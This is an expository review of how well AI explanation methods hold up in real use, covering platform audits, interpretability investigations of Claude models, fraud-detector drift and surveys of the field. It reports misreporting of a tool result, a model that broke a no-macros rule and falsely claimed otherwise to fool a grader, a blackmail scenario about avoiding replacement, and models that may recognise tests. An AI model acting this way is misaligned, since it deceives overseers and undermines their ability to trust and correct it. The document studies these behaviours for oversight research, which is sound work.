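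The audit shows that the comment claim was false about the user, but not necessarily about the recommender. If TikTok had wrongly recorded comments for this account and used them to choose videos, the explanation would accurately describe a faulty system. This seems unlikely for a third of the videos, but only TikTok could rule it out. Either way, a user who stopped commenting to change the feed would be wasting their effort. No person read these explanations, so the audit measured how often they were false but not what harm they did.

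### Later audits of platforms

Findings about a live platform can go out of date quickly. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues re-ran earlier experiments, including one from more than three years before, on what shapes the TikTok feed, not on whether TikTok's explanations are true. The earlier study had found that following a creator had the most influence and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. In the new experiments, watching had the strongest effect. The replication took about nine person-months, partly because TikTok had changed the structure of its web pages. The results depended heavily on details such as the bots' interests and the choice of metric. The 34 per cent figure therefore describes TikTok at the time of the audit, and the explanations may have become better or worse since.

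The replication also produced a second kind of reference answer. European data protection law lets people request the data a company holds about them, and the researchers requested the data on their own bots. The data suggested that the recommender may have ignored the bots' likes and follows in some experiments. Following did not seem to work on TikTok's website even for ordinary accounts.

Audits that use bots can wrongly find an explanation misleading if the platform did not count the bot's clicks. For example, a researcher whose bot has clicked "like" on fifty videos might accuse TikTok of concealing the influence of those likes when TikTok never counted them. The zero-comment finding doesn't have this problem, because an uncounted click can't create a comment.

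Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature is harder to check. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024) uses a survey of users to compare these explanations with the company's own commitments, for ads about parenting and about body weight control. One part of each explanation lists the advertiser's choices, such as interests and location. This part has a definite right answer, but ordinary users can't see the advertiser's actual settings to check it. Another part, added in 2023, is meant to list the user's earlier activity that influenced the ad. Facebook generates this list with machine-learning models similar to those that help to deliver the ads. Users may remember the activity but can't tell whether it played any part, and because the models are only similar, the list may not match what influenced the ad.

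Many recommendations come with no explanation to audit. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025) reports that X explained its ads but not the posts or accounts it recommended, and that Instagram explained ads and posts but not reels, its short videos. More recent work on TikTok has turned from explanations to how much control users have over their feed. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) audits the mobile app to measure this control, after complaints that the "Not Interested" button does not stop unwanted videos.

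Auditing a lender this way would be much harder. Researchers can open as many TikTok accounts as they like, but applying for loans in the names of invented people could be fraud. A refusal letter also contains little about the applicant's past that she could prove false, and a lender with an interest in how she reacts can shape the explanation.

### Tracing odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

AI companies also use explanations internally to investigate their own models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used NLAs to assess the model, and they could also inspect the model's training data. Since NLA descriptions often contain false details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated them as a source of hypotheses and looked for other evidence.

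In the first case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. One message that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but that does not seem to explain the language of the answer. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

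The team then examined five transcripts in which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model began writing in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from slight cues. The team later found data of this kind.

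The second case began when automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

According to the NLA descriptions, the model worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. The team checked this with *attribution graphs*, which use gradients to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was reading the problem, before the tool had returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

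### What independent confirmation adds

A second method adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that half of the hypotheses researchers get from NLA descriptions are right, and that a second method confirms 90 per cent of the right ones. If it also confirms 20 per cent of the wrong ones, a confirmed hypothesis has an 82 per cent chance of being right. If it shares most of the NLA's errors and confirms 80 per cent of the wrong ones, the chance is only 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent before the check.

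The training data are the better check in this respect, because the bad pairs were in the files regardless of what the verbalizer wrote. Finding them shows that the hypothesis was useful, but not that the descriptions were accurate. The verbalizer is itself a copy of a Claude model, so it may have had the same habit of guessing languages and added "Russian" when the activation contained only vague cues. An engineer might also have suspected a translation error just from seeing Russian answers to English questions. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would be the most direct test of whether they caused the switching.

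Attribution graphs are less independent because they also interpret the model's activations and depend on the labels given to sparse-autoencoder features. But the features come from a different training process, and the label "ends with 91" is simple enough to check on many sums.

The graphs also don't settle the most worrying question in the second case, which is whether the model planned to deceive. They support the claim that the model had calculated 491 in advance, but it could have done so with or without such a plan. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote the misreported answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. That inference depends on the absence of any earlier mention of deception, but experiments with hints have shown that NLA descriptions can omit influences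 that a probe detects.

In a third case, involving the later model Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions did suggest an intention to mislead. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions portrayed this line as a trick to fool the grader. Reading the script is enough to confirm that the line is false, but not to establish why the model wrote it.

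Selected cases like these show that NLA descriptions can lead researchers to something true, but not how often that happens. The published cases could look the same whether the team followed up two hypotheses and confirmed both or followed up twenty and confirmed two. Estimating reliability would require a list of every hypothesis the researchers took from the descriptions during an audit, including the ones they didn't confirm.

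An NLA description also deserves less weight when it fits an existing suspicion than when nobody expected it, because readers can more easily find what they are looking for in a long and partly false text. For example, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its written calculations repeatedly came to 24. Before using the NLA, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers.

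### Test transcripts and real traffic

The same research includes a more systematic comparison that used recorded conversations from real use. Developers want to know whether a model can tell that it is being tested, since it might then behave better than it would with customers. Some models write that they suspect a test, but others may suspect one without saying so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and generated an NLA description for each token. A language model judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model 97 per cent of the time. The team applied the procedure to 16 evaluations and to several kinds of real traffic, including coding sessions by Anthropic's staff and conversations that users had allowed the company to use for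 training.

It flagged 2 of the 50 coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

The low rate in coding sessions suggests that the descriptions rarely mention a test wrongly. If each of the 50 descriptions had an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the procedure would flag about 39 per cent of ordinary transcripts, because one mention is enough. The 5 per cent line is less secure, since a result of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5 and 14 per cent.

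The researchers knew whether each transcript came from a test, and this served as the reference answer. They could not observe whether the model believed it was being tested. A model might recognise the style of a well-known science exam without concluding anything about its own situation, and the verbalizer might recognise that style too. The judge was supposed to separate descriptions that mention a test from those that only describe a task's format, but the team found this distinction hard to specify.

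In a further experiment, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and the share rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. These results suggest that the descriptions change with something in the model connected with testing, although both interventions could also affect how strongly the model represents an exam format.

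One evaluation provided a better reference answer because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. In this scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The NLA procedure flagged fewer of these transcripts than a simple reading of the model's own words did, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses that run to thousands. But even at tokens right next to the written suspicion, the NLA descriptions often did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

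### Monitoring and incident investigations

Using an NLA to monitor a model that serves the public is much harder than using one to check a few transcripts before release. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, which are common in their audits. They expect simpler tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders to be easier to run on a large scale.

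Anthropic wants to use interpretability on deployed models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, describes the team's shift from long-term research to present-day safety work. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming less useful for monitoring, as newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. This wording suggests that the evaluation is unfinished.

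The team has also helped to investigate real incidents in which AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. These investigations are closer to live use than the Opus 4.6 cases. Investigators can use logs to establish what a model did, but Lindsey notes that the investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, which they cannot check against a log. They are also under more pressure to find an answer after an incident, because the developer has to give the public a cause.

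Outside the AI companies, the bank Barclays has been developing its own monitor. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a "research setup" that inspects AI agents and flags when they are about to do something risky. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two of the bank's quantitative analysts about their method, which relies on *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Both reports appeared on Risk.net, a finance news site, whose summaries of the system include no measurement of fidelity.

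The two analysts, Tatsat and Shater (2025), had already experimented with such tools in *Beyond the Black Box*, applying them to trading strategies, sentiment analysis, and the detection of bias and false statements. They believed this was the first application of mechanistic interpretability in finance and described the approach as "not yet widely adopted". On this evidence, the Barclays monitor shows that a bank is interested in the method, but not that the method works in daily business.

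A bank could test a monitor for AI agents by counting the risky actions it misses and the harmless ones it flags. This would be a useful measure of detection, but it wouldn't show whether the explanations attached to the alarms are true. Suppose the monitor blocks an unauthorised payment and labels the cause as deception, when the agent had misread its spending limit. Blocking the payment was right, but the label would lead the bank to look for dishonesty in the model when it should rewrite the agent's instructions.

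### Old explanations on new transactions

Most deployed models are far simpler than Claude, and their owners retrain them as the data change. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) studied how this affects explanations of fraud alerts. The October study replays recorded transactions from a 2019 competition in their original order. It is further from live use than the audits above, because no fraud analyst read the explanations and no criminal could react to the system, but Ozechi had full access to every model and could test each explanation directly.

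Ozechi used the earliest 60 per cent of the transactions as training data and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 each. In each window, between 54 and 70 per cent of the 376 features had a noticeably different distribution than in the training data. Two tests showed no sign that the relationship between the features and fraud had changed, so this was data drift alone.

The detector was an *isolation forest*, which splits the data at random again and again. Unusual transactions tend to end up alone after fewer splits, which gives them a higher anomaly score. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a transaction through these splits and gives each split's feature a credit of

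$$\lambda=\frac{\text{training samples before the split}}{\text{training samples on the transaction's side after it}}$$

A split that leaves the transaction in a group of 10 out of 1,000 gives its feature 100 points, while an even split gives 2. The method adds each feature's points across all the trees and scales the totals to sum to one.

Ozechi trained one model on the early data and left it fixed, then trained four others, each on one later window. Ozechi measured fidelity by replacing a transaction's five highest-ranked features with their median values from the training period and recording how much the anomaly score changed. For the fixed model, this change fell from 3.49 per cent in the first window to 3.17 per cent in the fourth, a relative decline of 9 per cent. It also ended lower than it began for all four retrained models.

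This decline could have happened even if the explanations stayed equally accurate. In the same period, the fixed model's explanations spread credit slightly more widely across features, with the top five features' share falling from 0.18 to 0.17. If the model was relying on more features, replacing five of them should change the model's score less, so even an accurate explanation would do worse on this test.

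The second experiment tested whether an explanation from the old model still applies after an update. Ozechi retrained the model on all the data up to each window. The old and new models each ranked a transaction's features, and Ozechi then measured how much the new model's score changed when each model's top five features were replaced.

| Window | New model's own explanation | Old model's explanation | Five random features |
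|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% |

The old explanations had about 14 to 16 times the effect of random ones, but only 72 to 77 per cent of the effect of fresh ones. An analyst who relied on an old explanation would be looking at features that mattered to the new model, though often not the ones that mattered most.

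The gap was about as large in the first window as in the last, so drift may not have caused it. In the first window, the old and new models shared at least six-sevenths of their training data. Training an isolation forest also involves randomness, so two forests trained on identical data would rank some features differently. A useful control would be to retrain the old model on its original data with a new random seed and test how well the old explanations fit the retrained model. If they also reached only 75 per cent, the gap would come from replacing the model rather than from changes in the data. Ozechi's practical advice, to generate new explanations after every update, is sensible either way.

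Ozechi also concludes that tracking a detector's accuracy is not enough to reveal a loss of fidelity, but the data support this only weakly, because accuracy fell as well. The fixed model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, dropped from 0.27 to 0.20, so a bank that watched only this score would have had a warning.

The absolute effects are also small. The five features listed in even the best explanations together changed the anomaly score by only about 4 per cent, and the fixed model's top five received less than a fifth of the total credit. For this detector, a short list of reasons omits most of what went into the score, even when the list is up to date. The study covers one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method, so other systems could behave differently.

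### Stable explanations of a failing model

In *FMMO* (September 2026), Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan studied the opposite situation, in which the explanations stay the same while the model gets worse. They trained models on data about criminal defendants, borrowers and household spending, then altered the test data, mostly by adding random noise or multiplying features by random factors. This is the furthest of these studies from live use, though in one experiment they used a natural change by training the models on US household spending from 2017 to 2019 and testing them on data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

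The lists of the most important SHAP features could remain stable after the change even when the models' accuracy fell. In some cases, false alarms became much more common for a protected group, such as people of a certain age or ethnicity, and this did not show in the SHAP scores.

Zafar and colleagues call this stability misleading, but the SHAP scores may well have been faithful to the models. The models did not change during the experiment, so they could have kept using the same features in the same way and been wrong more often because the inputs no longer resembled the training data. SHAP was not designed to show whether a model is still working, so engineers cannot rely on a steady list of features as evidence that it is. Zafar and colleagues reasonably recommend monitoring the inputs and the model's confidence as well.

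## Surveys of research and practice, and why deployment is rarely studied

Audits of live platforms and replays of real transactions seem to be rare, but a handful of examples can't show how rare. That requires surveying a large body of research and counting how many studies used each method.

### What 617 machine-learning papers claimed

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. Most of the papers date from 2023 and 2024, though the detailed results also include ICLR 2025. The team searched abstracts by keyword, then used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the papers whose main subject was explainability and to answer the same 20 yes/no questions about each.

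| What the paper claimed to do | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Test fidelity | 56% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Define explainability formally | 11% |
| Run a user study | 11% |

None of the 20 questions was about deployment. The closest was whether a paper demonstrated a concrete downstream impact. Gemini answered yes for 76 per cent of papers, but finding a spurious correlation in a laboratory model was enough for a yes. The survey therefore does not count deployment studies, even though Moshkovitz and colleagues start from the claim that explanations rarely influence real work.

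To check Gemini, they picked 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random, answered them by hand and agreed with it on 22. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent, and the check can't show which questions Gemini handled badly. Errors matter most for the low figures. If Gemini wrongly marked one in ten papers without a user study as having one, it would report about 10 per cent even if no paper had run one. An error rate that high seems unlikely for such a simple question. The 77 per cent is more reliable, because if Gemini gave the wrong answer for 12 per cent of the papers that should have been a yes and 12 per cent of those that should have been a no, the true share would be higher, at about 86 per cent.

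Gemini recorded only what the papers claimed, so a bad fidelity test counted the same as a good one. The malnutrition audit in Madagascar would have counted as having tested fidelity, even though its fidelity formula contradicted its text.

The 56 per cent is also hard to interpret because it covers papers on different kinds of explanation. By Gemini's count, half of the papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations. A short decision tree is its own explanation, so a paper about one has no fidelity to test. The published figures don't give the share of post-hoc papers that test fidelity, but it may well be higher than 56 per cent.

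A much larger survey found a far lower share of papers with human studies. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability. Only 253 included terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and 128 of those (0.7 per cent of the total) reported some kind of human study.

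The two counts are hard to reconcile. Eleven per cent of 617 is roughly 65 papers, so three conferences would have produced half as many user studies in about two years as Suh and colleagues found in their whole collection. Either Gemini classified papers as user studies too readily or the keyword search missed many studies. The 0.7 per cent is also a share of a very broad set of papers, since a paper can mention interpretability without proposing anything that people could test. User studies are clearly uncommon, but neither figure is precise.

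### What 34 users of explanation methods reported

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 people who had used post-hoc methods about a recent project. Twenty-four worked in academia and six in industry, so the answers reflect research practice more than deployment. Fifteen (44.1 per cent) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight (23.5 per cent) had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and the other three were not sure.

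Many of those who did check were checking plausibility. Fifteen people compared the explanation with expert knowledge, which was the most common method. An explanation that correctly showed a model's strange reasoning would fail that comparison. Twelve used a quantitative metric, and four ran a user study.

Moshkovitz and colleagues write that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has proved them relevant to real work. That may be true, but none of the survey's questions covered why people had not used a metric. Convenience alone could explain it, given that eighteen people had chosen their explanation method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it.

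Most respondents were still satisfied. Fifteen (44.1 per cent) said the method had helped significantly with their goals, 11 (32.4 per cent) said it had helped moderately, and one said it had not helped at all. People who liked their results may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

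These answers deserve more or less weight depending on the respondent's goal. Eighteen people wanted to debug or improve a model, and an engineer who follows a false explanation will often find that the suggested fix doesn't work. Twenty wanted to increase trust, and a false explanation can do that as well as a true one. The published results don't show which goals the satisfied respondents had.

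### Counts from medicine and other fields

Reviewers in medicine have counted the methods researchers use to test explanations, and some have also recorded whether the systems reached clinicians. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) covered 371 studies, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) covered 61. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) covered 62 studies of software that advises clinicians, and *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covered 20 studies of scans done at the patient's side.

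| Field | Studies | Tests of the explanations | Contact with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer imaging | 371 | 10 relied on quantitative metrics | 45 connected the model to a decision support system, fully or partly |
| Dental imaging | 61 | None tested fidelity | 28 had experts review the explanations |
| Clinical decision support | 62 | 16 measured fidelity | 18 reported clinician feedback, usability tests or pilots |
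| Point-of-care imaging | 20 | None tested whether clinicians understood them | 2 showed explanations to clinical users |

The 45 cancer studies come closest to a count of live use, but they are best treated as an upper limit. According to the abstract, few of the systems achieved actual clinical deployment, although a later passage describes 34 of them in those terms. The share rose from 6 per cent of the studies up to 2023 to 17 per cent of those from 2024. Even the ten studies with quantitative metrics are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Fotopoulos and colleagues note, most such metrics measured the quality of the model's predictions rather than its explanations.

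The count of zero fidelity tests in dental imaging depends on a strict definition, since eight studies did measure something about their explanations. But 56 of the 61 studies checked whether the heatmap fell in an anatomically sensible place, which tests plausibility rather than fidelity. Only one study measured whether clinicians trusted the explanations.

Abbas and colleagues report in the abstract of their review that there is no research on fidelity, trust or usability in real-world settings, but in the body they mention a small number of pilots inside hospital dashboards or record systems. These pilots suggest that real-world research was rare rather than absent. A later paper, *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, repeats the abstract's claim as a finding and leaves out the pilots.

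Other reviews found a similar lack of evidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* included 51 studies and excluded 90 others at the last stage of selection because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which covers biomedical imaging and sensing, found no formal study of whether explanations improved users' trust or decisions.

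*The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026) sorted 219 papers by the stage of a system's life that they are meant to address, from preparing data to running the finished product, and found that most address deployment. This does not mean that most of them studied deployed systems. A paper on explaining a system's alerts to its operators belongs in that group even if the system was never used outside the laboratory. The review also found that researchers have not sufficiently validated the reliability of explanation methods.

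*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes the available finance surveys as mainly examining whether someone can interpret, justify or audit a model's outputs. It also warns that an explainable model can still be fragile. A regulator could not learn from either point how many lenders have measured the explanations they send out.

None of these reviews counts live studies of the newest methods. Many of the 617 conference papers concern sparse autoencoders, but Gemini was not asked where anyone used them. The medical reviews mostly cover heatmaps and feature scores, and Abbas and colleagues write that explanations from large language models were absent or barely present in their sample. None of the counts includes activation verbalizers, so the evidence about their use consists of a few cases their developers chose to publish.

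### Why so few studies look at explanations in use

None of the surveys tested why deployment research is rare, so the evidence about causes is indirect. Part of the shortage comes from limited testing of AI models in general. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 717 radiology devices with US marketing approval, of which only 33 had been tested prospectively, meaning in tests planned in advance and run on new cases. Only two of the 61 dental studies tried their model on data from another institution or region. If researchers seldom test a model in use, they will seldom test its explanations there.

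A more specific cause is that researchers are rewarded for new methods. The surveys document that most papers propose one, but the reward is an inference. Moshkovitz and colleagues hint at it when they ask reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right. They also suggest, from anecdote, that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because these are slow and expensive. Martens and colleagues argue that researchers' own interests drive the field more than the needs of applications, which they call the "inmates running the asylum", but they do not measure this. The 77 per cent figure does not prove that explainability is unusual, because the survey has no comparable figure for other areas of machine learning.

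The lack of a reference answer is a documented difficulty. The 15 respondents who did not know how to check an explanation are evidence of it, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that existing fidelity tests measure different things, so a method can pass one and fail another. This difficulty may keep people from studying deployed systems, but that is only an inference, and a weak one for simple models. A bank can easily run a deletion test on its own model, because the test needs no reference answer. A verbalizer's claim about what a model was planning is much harder to check.

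Outsiders can't run even the deletion test without access to the model. Some restrictions on access are documented in medicine, where only 65 of the 371 cancer studies shared their code and 85 used data that were not open to others. Access to the weights and user traffic of commercial AI systems also seems to be restricted, but this is inferred from how the published work was done. For example, Anthropic's own researchers did the comparison of test transcripts with real traffic. Restricted access would explain why independent studies are rare, but not why the owners publish so little. Some owners may test their explanations and not publish the results.

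Owners may also have no duty to measure fidelity, though this is also an inference. Fotopoulos and colleagues say the European AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They mention no requirement to measure whether an explanation accurately describes the model, and they ask whether developers are building explanations for clinicians or for paperwork. Only three of the 34 survey respondents named complying with regulations as a goal. A lender that voluntarily measures fidelity risks finding a problem it would then have to fix or disclose.

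Good results in tests that are easier to run can make a field study look unnecessary. Researchers have documented that some benchmarks reward a verbalizer for answers it could give without seeing an activation, but the effect on later research is an inference. Studies with people can mislead in a similar way. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, describe an experiment in which 32 people used short or detailed explanations of the training data to assess AI systems. The detailed versions raised perceived trust and understanding, and participants preferred them despite the extra mental effort. These results are a success by the usual measures, but people can feel that they understand more than they do. Anik and Bunt think the practical harm may appear only with sustained or high-stakes use, which their experiment did not include.

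The speed of change is the least convincing of the proposed causes, at least for older methods. It does make audits harder, as the TikTok replication showed, and it leaves reviews out of date. The review on cancer imaging appeared in May 2026 but included no studies from after 2024. The claim that rapid change also stops people from starting audits is an inference. It may be true of verbalizers, which are new and describe models that companies replace within months. But LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, so researchers have had about nine years to study them in banks and hospitals. For those methods, weak incentives seem a better explanation than technical obstacles.

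### The case for fast progress, and a checklist

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to settle what explanations are for and how to evaluate them before prioritizing more methods. They don't ask for a pause, and their criticism is not mainly aimed at research that studies model internals for scientific understanding.

The first objection is that many existing methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them and explore others instead of building theory around them. The reply is that foundations can be clear goals and tests, which would also apply to future methods, rather than theorems about current ones.

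Another objection is that foundational work may take years to produce anything practitioners can act on, while new methods can give them useful results now. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that sound principles may bring larger and more lasting gains in the long run. That is possible, but it does little to help an engineer with a faulty model today. Their survey also gives the objection some support, since 26 of the 34 respondents found explanations at least moderately helpful without any agreed foundations.

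The last objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error, with theory following later, and explainability could do the same. They reply that deep learning's progress could be measured by how well its predictions improved, whereas explainability has no such signal. That claim is too strong for some uses. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the cause of a model's odd behaviour, and self-explanations helped observers predict what a model would do. Researchers can measure how well explanations support debugging and prediction, and improve them by trial and error. But the agents used a kind of description that often contains false details, so a method can become more useful for debugging without its statements becoming more accurate. Someone who has to rely on a single statement, such as a loan applicant, needs that statement to be accurate.

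To put their position into practice, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five questions to ask of any explainability paper:

1. Does it define its goal precisely, given who will use the explanation and for what?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test fidelity in a way that fits the goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete real-world application?
5. Does it evaluate the method with people in the intended setting?

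They say that earlier papers have met each of these separately, though perhaps none meets them all. Asking the first question would have exposed the problem with the zero gradient in the loan example, because a gradient's formula, however exact, is unrelated to what the applicant wants to know.

Only the fifth question concerns real use. If a study in the intended setting is impossible, the question allows researchers to use an automated score instead, provided someone has shown that the score predicts how well people do on the task. This could save a lot of money, but it still requires at least one careful study with people for each kind of task. A score that predicted doctors' performance in one hospital might also stop doing so after the patients or the model changed. The checklist is for papers, so it does not require anyone to repeat the evaluation when that happens.

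## What would count as resolving a misleading-explanation failure

A bank that discovers its refusal letters mislead people could respond in three ways. It could send the applicant on 29,900 a correct explanation. It could show that its explanation method seldom misleads applicants. Or it could change how it lends, so that nobody has to rely on the explanation. The bank might call any of these a solution, but each needs different evidence, and doing one doesn't achieve the others.

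### Correcting, bounding and removing

Correcting one explanation requires a reference answer for that case. If a bank presents "approved at 30,000" as the closest counterfactual, it is claiming both that the model approves at an income of 30,000 and that no lower income would be enough. One query to the model checks the first claim, and another 99, one for each whole-number income from 29,901 to 29,999, check the second. The correction also has to reach the applicant before they act on the old letter, and it provides no evidence about anyone else's letter. A verbal description of an activation may have no reference answer at all, in which case the developer can only withdraw the claim.

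Putting a bound on how often a method misleads requires a random sample of its explanations from a stated use, which specifies the method, the model version, the readers, and what they rely on the explanations for. "SHAP is reliable" is too vague to test, but a random sample could test whether fewer than one in a hundred claims in this quarter's refusal letters are false.

If a fix removes the need for an explanation, the evidence must show that readers can get what they wanted from the explanation without it. If applicants want to know what income would be enough, a web form that runs the bank's model on any income they enter would tell them. If the bank publishes its rule instead, someone has to confirm that the bank uses that rule to make its decisions. Just stopping the explanations doesn't count, because applicants would still have to guess what income is enough.

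### What a method would have to pass

The parts of a testable standard for the bounded rate come from different earlier sources. The checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues contains only some of them.

The basic test is to check an explanation's claims one by one, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with NLA descriptions, because a score for the whole explanation can hide false details. Omissions need a separate check, since a bank makes no false claim when it doesn't tell a rejected woman that its model would have approved a man. To catch them, the auditor should write down beforehand what question the reader will use the explanation to answer, and count a failure whenever the explanation points to the wrong answer.

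True claims can also be uninformative. If every refused applicant gets a letter saying that income affected the decision, the auditor may find no errors. A null baseline of the kind that Méloux and colleagues propose would reveal this problem. One simple version swaps the letters between applicants and repeats the check. If the swapped letters are right 97 per cent of the time and the real ones 99 per cent, the letters contain little information about the individual. The standard should therefore set in advance how far the real letters' accuracy must exceed the baseline.

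The provider shouldn't do the checking alone, because it may gain from a good result. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers an external examiner who investigates decisions or explanations on behalf of the person affected. The examiner should also be able to query the model, because of the sampling problem that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg identified.

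A passing result also has to expire. As Bove and colleagues recommend, the test should be repeated whenever the model is updated or the inputs shift beyond a limit set beforehand.

Finally, readers should make better decisions with the explanation than without it, on cases that include wrong advice. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for evaluation with people in the intended setting, and the *JAMA* experiment with biased models shows why a true explanation isn't enough. This is probably the most expensive part to test. A study needs about 390 wrong-advice judgments per group, even if all are independent, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of AI errors that people correct. Each group in the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues had 80.

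### Checking 299 claims

How many claims would an auditor have to check? If a share $p$ of all claims is false and the auditor draws $n$ at random, the chance of finding no false claim is $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 1 per cent,

$$0.99^{298}\approx 0.0500,\qquad 0.99^{299}\approx 0.0495$$

and the first of these is very slightly above 0.05. So 299 is the smallest sample for which a method with a false-claim rate of 1 per cent or more would come through clean less than 5 per cent of the time. This is what it means to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 1 per cent, which would also depend on what one had reason to believe before the audit.

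A single false claim raises the bound, because a method with a somewhat higher rate of false claims could easily produce 298 true claims and one false one.

| False claims found | Upper limit on the rate after 299 checks | Checks needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

The auditor has to choose the sample size before checking any claims. Suppose they plan to pass a method if 299 checks find no false claims, but they find one, add 174 checks to reach 473, and pass the method if the added checks find none. A method with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent would then pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5, because it gets a second chance.

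The clean-sample rule can also fail good methods. A method with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted level, would get through 299 checks without an error only 22 per cent of the time. An auditor who wants to avoid failing such methods should plan a larger sample and allow a few errors.

The bound holds only for the population that the auditor sampled. If the 299 claims come from one bank's letters between January and March, they are not evidence about another bank. They are not evidence about the same bank's next model either, unless somebody shows that it behaves like the current one. Even within that quarter, the bound applies only to the average rate across all claims. If 5 per cent of applicants are self-employed, the sample will include about 15 claims about them, and finding no errors in those 15 only puts the rate for that group below 18 per cent. A method could be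 wrong about one self-employed applicant in ten and still pass. If the bank picks the letters itself, the calculation doesn't apply.

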